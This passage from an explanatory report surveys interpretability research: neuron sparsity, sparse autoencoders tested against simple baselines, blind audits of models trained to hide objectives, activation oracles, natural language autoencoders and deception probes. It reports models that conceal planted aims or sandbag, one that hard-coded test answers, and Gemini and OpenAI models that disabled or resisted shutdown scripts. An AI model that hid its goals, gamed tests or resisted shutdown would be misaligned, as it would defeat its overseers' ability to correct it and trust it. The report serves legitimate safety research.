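On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion paper promised in Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Besides the words that activate a neuron, they look at the surrounding parts of the network that are involved each time it fires, and group similar cases into "modes". One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. AI agents write the descriptions, and the tests of them include predicting a neuron's activations, as OpenAI did in 2023, and writing new text intended to activate it. These tests are a better answer to Nanda's objection than a count of neurons with one main meaning.

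To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each word or word fragment and set the others to zero. If the model still predicted the next word well, the weaker activations couldn't have mattered much. They used a version of Qwen divided into many small networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them at a time. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. They did not change one expert that is always active.

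A small rise in average loss can come from a large rise in rare cases. If the loss is normally 2 per word, a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058. Predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or the loss could rise by 5.8 on one word in a hundred and stay the same on the others. A developer looking for rare failures would need to know which of these had happened.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

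The falling share fits Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower as models grow, but the rising number counts against his hope that larger models will be easier to understand, at least for anyone explaining a particular answer, because they must consider more neurons for each word. The test doesn't show whether those neurons have clear meanings, so it can't settle the main dispute.

Researchers outside Goodfire had already found support for a more modest version of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. If neurons work as well, researchers can study the original network instead of an approximation of it, and would avoid the error terms that leave part of every attribution graph unexplained. This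 advantage doesn't require every neuron to have one meaning, and it may be the more lasting part of the argument.

### Naming the parts and knowing what they do together

Several people at OpenAI saw the essay as a turning point, and one called it possibly "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, thought it was merely fine, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Yudkowsky replied with a sceptical parable, although thezvi thinks he became slightly less pessimistic. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier.

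Part of the disagreement is about what a complete set of labels would achieve. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels could be accurate without alerting anyone to the plan. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

Cammarata could reply that something in the network has to respond to the combination. Suppose a later neuron adds the activations of the pointed-object and sock neurons, subtracts 1.5 and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is 0.5 if both activations are 1, and 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. This later neuron would also be in the inventory, and a researcher who examined its effects might discover the plan. The reply works if a single neuron detects the combination, but if hundreds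 of neurons each respond to it weakly, as one of their minor meanings, a list of main meanings would leave it out.

He argues for studying the whole network before looking for anything in particular. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point but too crude a category, because deceptive behaviour probably results from many smaller parts whose details matter. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer makes the next one easier. But a wrong answer in a crossword also makes its neighbours harder to get right, and AI tools can produce wrong labels very quickly.

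Researchers could label every part of a network correctly and still not know how the network combines them. The clock and pizza networks differed in how they combined their parts. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. He seems to be referring to knowledge of how the parts combine, and his figure is probably a rough judgement. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, which counts parts with a recognisable main function.

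## Comparisons of interpretability tools with simpler methods

Labels for the parts of a network matter for safety only if people can use them. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, and one feature seems to respond to lying. She presents ten transcripts in which the model lies, and the feature is active in all ten. These examples don't show how often the feature is active when the model is honest, or how many lies it misses in transcripts she didn't pick. They also don't show that the feature detects lies better than a simpler method, since a search for the word "honestly" might have found the same ten transcripts.

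To learn whether a feature inside a model is useful for detecting lies, a researcher needs a task with known answers, such as a thousand transcripts that people have sorted into lies and truths. She also has to try a simple method on the same transcripts, because finding 80 per cent of the lies is no improvement if a word search finds 85 per cent. Some of the transcripts should be unlike the ones she used to set up the detector, because a detector built on lies about homework may fail on lies about money, and developers worry most about kinds of lies that nobody has collected examples of yet.

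Sparse autoencoders went through more of these comparisons than most tools, because researchers had put so much work into them.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in user requests. Using Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, they compared an ordinary probe, which had access to all the activations at one layer, with a classifier that could use only between one and 50 of the autoencoder's features. They expected the restricted classifier to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to pick up coincidental patterns in its training data.

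The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by putting them inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in a question about making a bomb. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training examples.

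The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, and they also handled new requests of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do especially well. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

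The researchers then trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had lost information that mattered mostly for requests unlike the training data. A better autoencoder might keep that information. But harmful intent may also be a loose mixture of many concepts, and then even a perfect autoencoder would have no short list of features for it.

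Because the baseline scored 0.999, the comparison could show that autoencoders were worse, but it left them almost no room to do better. The ordinary probes also benefited from the autoencoder. In an early version of the task, one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the final tests, and they doubt they would have noticed it with ordinary probes alone.

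### A hundred and thirteen tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at far more tasks, using 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For most comparisons they imagined two practitioners, one choosing among five standard classification methods and the other choosing among the same five plus classifiers built on autoencoder features. Each picked the method that did best on one set of examples, and the researchers scored that choice on a separate set. Without the separate set, the practitioner with more methods would have more chances to get a high score by luck, and so would seem to do better even if the extra methods added nothing.

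With plenty of training data, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder method for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they thought meaningful features should help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. Autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

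The researchers also changed the test examples for eight tasks. In one task, recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Someone who had read only the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages, especially if they had heard of features that do.

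Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder features. Their classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which autoencoders beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baselines still used only the last word, and when they could use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted autoencoders to do well.

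Another, more appealing use of interpretability tools is to find errors in labelled data. A feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels for 25 per cent of a sample of 1,000 sentences. The feature was much better than an ordinary classifier at judging those disputed sentences, but the researchers later found that the classifier would also have led them to the labelling errors.

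### Recognising a concept and producing it

Detection is only one use for a feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested steering, using 500 concepts taken from published labels of autoencoder features. A method first had to recognise texts that contained a concept, then make a Gemma model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

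3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A model that responds to a request for a recipe by declaring that it is the Golden Gate Bridge gets 0, however fluently it does so.

The table gives the averages that Wu and colleagues report. The "difference of averages" method subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

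| Method | Recognising (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The autoencoder's recognition score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used examples to choose the feature, which suggests that many of the failures came from bad labels rather than bad features. But counting words scored 0.914 without any access to the model, so most concepts could evidently be recognized from the vocabulary of the texts. A good score on this part of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents.

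For steering, telling the model to include the concept worked best, and autoencoders were far behind. Probes did even worse, although they were nearly the best at recognizing concepts. This shows that a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at making the model produce it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for autoencoder features whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters and used those features to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the results were about as good as AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting.

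The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum topics than on those concepts, perhaps because the topics were simpler, and LoRA might well have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench applied one steering strength to every feature, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal still shows that well-chosen features can steer far better than AxBench's average. But they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking labels than for commercial use.

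### Networks that have learned nothing

The poor results were surprising partly because autoencoders had done well on the field's usual measures. In one of these, a language model describes a feature, and the feature is rated as more interpretable the better that description predicts where else the feature is active. OpenAI scored neurons in a similar way in 2023.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on anything the network has learned. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. Then they trained autoencoders on both versions and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those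 from the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control where fresh random noise replaced every word.

A random network can produce describable features because it still turns different words into different activations. If "river" always starts from the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "river", which is easy to describe. Most features of the random networks were active mainly on one or a few words. In the trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of features that represent more abstract concepts.

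A high average score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found what the network learned, but the check doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless either. If pupils who skipped a course pass the exam as often as those who attended, the exam is a bad measure of the teaching, but the pupils who attended may still have learned a lot. The difference in the kinds of feature and the steering experiments both suggest that features from trained networks do reflect something the networks learned. A random network can't produce sensible conversation, so nobody could steer it towards talking about a bridge.

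In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations may be structured differently from the artificial data.

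Another test used autoencoders trained on real language models with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing specific facts in the model's output.

One of the restrictions still let features learn a good deal. Each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept the model uses. In Gemma 2 2B, where each direction is a list of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The experiment is therefore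 better evidence that the usual scores are lenient than that training an autoencoder achieves nothing.

### How Google DeepMind changed course

After their test, Smith and colleagues set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. They didn't consider their own result decisive, but several other teams had found similar weaknesses. Smith and colleagues also reasoned that if autoencoders were a great advance, tasks on which they beat simple methods should be easier to find.

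In December 2025 the team, which Nanda leads, announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Its members thought that goal was far out of reach and that the field's useful results had come from partial understanding. They now start with a safety problem and choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that would show progress on the problem. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and developing complicated tools only if those fail. They advise researchers who prefer to explore freely to set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then check whether their insight helps with some task.

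The team regretted spending much of 2024 on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It had not known what a given improvement would allow anyone to do.

One of its own investigations illustrates the new approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would shut down before finishing a series of mathematics problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, it always complied, so they investigated no further. Written reasoning can leave out what a model actually does, as Claude's account of its addition did, but the changed instruction tested the explanation separately. The explanation may not hold for other models, since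 some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Nanda also argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but can add a layer of defence. How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 10 per cent of harmful plans and a probe on its activations misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 2 per cent of the plans get past both. If the probe misses every plan that the monitor misses, 10 per cent still get through even with the probe. A method that works from activations may fail in different cases from one that reads text, which is a reason to use it even if it is less accurate.

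### Objections to judging by tasks

Scoring tools by performance may favour those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Counting words recognised AxBench's concepts almost as well as the best methods did, but it reveals nothing about the model. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could do very well in a test but fail against a model that deceives more carefully.

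The team answers that the task can itself test understanding. A researcher who thinks she has found a mechanism predicts what will happen when she changes part of it, then makes the change. The work on modular addition would easily pass such a test. This seems a good answer for anyone who chooses the tasks carefully, but it doesn't help with a published benchmark that scores only detection.

Other critics think the strategy itself is short-sighted. One replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for, especially within ten years. The team accepts that this may be right, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs. They want more practical work than is done now because they think researchers already lean towards what interests them. The objection is a strong one against requiring every project to name its use,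 but it is much weaker against controls like random networks, which researchers use to check whether they have found anything at all, useful or not.

For safety, the most important objection to these comparisons is that the simpler methods depend on knowing what to look for. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of requests already labelled harmful or harmless, and the successful methods in AxBench were trained on examples of each concept or at least given its name. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular fault has neither examples of it nor a name for it. An autoencoder trains without labels, so in principle it could reveal something nobody had thought to look for, as the question-mark feature did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and the Google DeepMind team still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery. The improved steering that Jørgensen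 and Hansen report lacks this advantage because it relies on topics that users had already tagged.

None of the comparisons above measured that kind of discovery. Korznikov and colleagues give reason to doubt that autoencoders would help with it, since theirs usually missed the rare features that matter most. A fair test would be to hide a fault in a model, give investigators no examples of it, and compare how often they find it with and without the tool.

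## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Since 2025, researchers have run blind audits that they call auditing games. One team trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Researchers usually call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that a tool should be judged by its uplift, meaning how much better investigators do with the tool than without it.

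Investigators need to start without knowing the fault, because evidence is easy to find once one knows the answer. Someone who knows that a model secretly favours Russia will notice a feature for Russian foreign policy in a long list of active features, but an investigator who doesn't know has no reason to pick it out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, cautions that a method that works once researchers know which models are sandbagging might not have worked in the blind search. Blind audits are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't investigate the same models blind again. That study had only ten models and one investigating team, so it could not estimate how often each method succeeds.

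### One aim behind dozens of habits

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, for example, a language model can raise its score by padding its answers instead of helping the user.

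*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team planted the aim. In the first stage, the training text included invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the team taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

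The auditors had to find the aim behind the model's habits. A developer who noticed only the chocolate could train the model to leave it out, but the model might still avoid telling sick people to see a doctor.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the planted aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it depended crucially on access to the training data. Both explanations can be right, because a feature can lead an auditor to the documents that activate it.

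A later Anthropic experiment with AI agents as auditors, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recount, helps to separate the two. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating text. A simple search can also find such text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the data from the first stage, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

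The game showed that people can find a hidden aim without being told what it is, but four attempts were too few to show how reliably they can do so. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate of about 20 to 99 per cent.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

To compare tools, researchers need many planted faults and investigators who don't already know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models with planted faults and had an AI agent investigate them, starting each attempt with no memory of the last.

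The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. The resulting models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of answers that kept the behaviour hidden, and the stricter one also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

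The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. This standard is generous because a developer with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

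| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model. Having the model continue raw text worked especially well on models trained on documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6 per cent. Those models had learned their flaw from the same kind of text, so the tool may work less well on flaws that arise in other ways.

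Interpretability tools helped in audits of some models and hindered audits of others. When models had learned their faults from documents and had the milder training against confessing them, the five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, and on these no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

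These averages hide some large effects. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, it succeeded in 8. But with either of two prompting tools it succeeded in 15, so even in this case the agent could find the fault without examining the model's internals.

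Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that reveal good evidence on their own often fail to help an investigating agent. Sometimes the agent does not use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts in which it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so unless a helper did the work. A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those attempts, they used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The agent may also see the evidence but miss its meaning. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions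 about coding.

A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence, so the results depend on the investigator as well as the tool. A tool that helps Claude Haiku 4.5 very little could help a skilled person a lot.

*Pando* (2026) uses another collection of models with planted faults to test when it is worth looking inside a model. These models follow hidden rules for simple decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the models worked at least as well as every method that looked inside them. Experiments on models that explain themselves truthfully may therefore underestimate how much interpretability could help when a model's explanations are misleading or missing.

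### Asking questions about activations

The agent in AuditBench had to work out what a list of features meant. An activation oracle instead answers questions about activations in ordinary language. It is a language model that researchers have trained to accept another model's activations as part of its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a question mark in the prompt as a placeholder for each activation list v, and changed the oracle's own activations h at that position to

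h + |h| · v/|v|,

where |h| is the length of h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 10), then v/|v| = (0, 1), and the result is (3, 9). The scaling keeps activations of very different sizes from overwhelming the oracle or having no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to reproduce the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the examples came from a model with a planted fault.

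The team then tried the oracles on such models. One set of 20 models gave users hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. It did at least as well as the best questioning method on two of three secret-keeping tests. In a fourth test, of models trained to give bad advice, it roughly matched an earlier interpretability method.

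The oracle was wrong about the secret words 79 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrongly and will usually answer even when it has little information. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the confidence an oracle states is no guide to whether it is right, so an auditor can't solve this by asking it how sure it is. Asking the same question twenty times and checking how often the answers agreed was more informative. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked better still, but the auditor has to list those answers in advance, and can't do so without knowing what kind of fault to expect.

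Some of the errors may come from the training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the examples about instructions and with the task of reproducing nearby words. It proposes using better conversations and taking activations from several layers at once.

### From activations to sentences and back

An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and a leading question may suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe activations without a question. They consist of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation list h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the error

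|h − ĥ|²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser produces several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The score is 1 minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

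This procedure doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that had produced the activations. They also checked whether the finished descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them or translating them into French before using them for reconstruction. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the words.

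The team tested the method on the model with the invented Oxford paper. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the new tool but no access to the training data. Without the tool it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that identified the habit as a known reward-model bias.

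This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a fault the auditor has no examples of. But the audit was only partly blind, because the researchers chose where to look using earlier work. They trained the autoencoder on activations from just before the middle of the network, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault would have to try several layers, which would be expensive. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights may have contained traces of the invented paper. An auditor could also start from a copy when examining a real model, but using one here makes the success less surprising.

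An auditor could also repeat the investigation. If each attempt succeeds 13 per cent of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Somebody would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones, and attempts by the same agent probably tend to fail for the same reasons.

### How often the descriptions are invented

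Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the text the model had been processing and found what they call a substantial rate of false claims. Broad themes were more often right than details. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

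Auditors can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model believes or intends in the same way, and those claims are usually why they use the tool. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by another method.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why training doesn't remove the false claims. In its experiments, making one claim in a description false moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the original activations, compared with 23.86 degrees for substituting the description of a different activation. Training therefore strongly rewards a description for identifying the right activation but hardly penalises one invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference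 was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

Researchers disagree about whether longer training leads to more false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's models, but in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that unsupported details increased in three families of open models. They slowed the increase by changing what the descriptions have to convey. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, and gave the method activations from several layers and positions. They found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful tool.

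A correct description can be weak evidence that a tool works if the tool would have produced the same description for other models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the differences between fine-tuned models and their originals. Most wrong words appeared rarely, but with one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions for which it was the wrong answer. The tool therefore deserved little credit when "book" was correct.

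### Deception probes and false alarms

A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of words to describe each activation, so checking everything a model does this way would take too much compute. A probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation, so developers could run one on every response. Researchers train deception probes on activations from honest and deceptive answers.

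*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that these probes scored above 0.96 AUROC on standard tests but became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training them on more varied styles largely solved this, raising the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that once an agent began to misbehave, the best probes flagged more of its steps than monitors that read its text, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

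A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive tasks when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when they allowed 1 per cent. The first result is weaker than it sounds because the false-alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per task. An honest task with 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm about 33 per cent of the time if the errors were independent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe could therefore detect only deception that left signs in the text.

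Even a much better probe would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones, and 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94 per cent. In general, the share of correct alarms is

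dr / (dr + f(1 − r)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the proportion of responses that are deceptive.

A developer who shut down a model after every alarm would almost always be responding to a false alarm. But the alarms do narrow the search, because a reviewer can find 95 of the 100 deceptive responses by reading about 1 per cent of all responses. Applying a second check with the same error rates to the flagged responses would leave about 90 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two checks make unrelated errors, as Nanda's layers of defence must also do.

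The probe is also more useful where deception is more common. If investigators have reason to think that one response in ten is deceptive, they can expect 91 per cent of the alarms to be correct. A developer can compare versions of a model by how often each sets off an alarm, without checking individual alarms. If deception rose from 1 response in 10,000 to 1 in 100 between versions, the share of responses that set off an alarm would almost double, from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent.

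### How planted faults differ from real ones

All these results depend on faults that researchers chose and planted. Developers mostly worry about faults that arise unintentionally while a model is learning many other things, and these may leave less obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The resulting models behaved much alike, but some quirks were far easier than others to find by examining the models' internals.

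The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model from a different family on each original model's answers. An investigator using activation oracles identified 41.1 per cent of the quirks in the original models but only 16.3 per cent in the models trained on their answers. Investigators generally did best when they could compare a model with a version from before the fault, but developers may not have such a version if the fault developed gradually.

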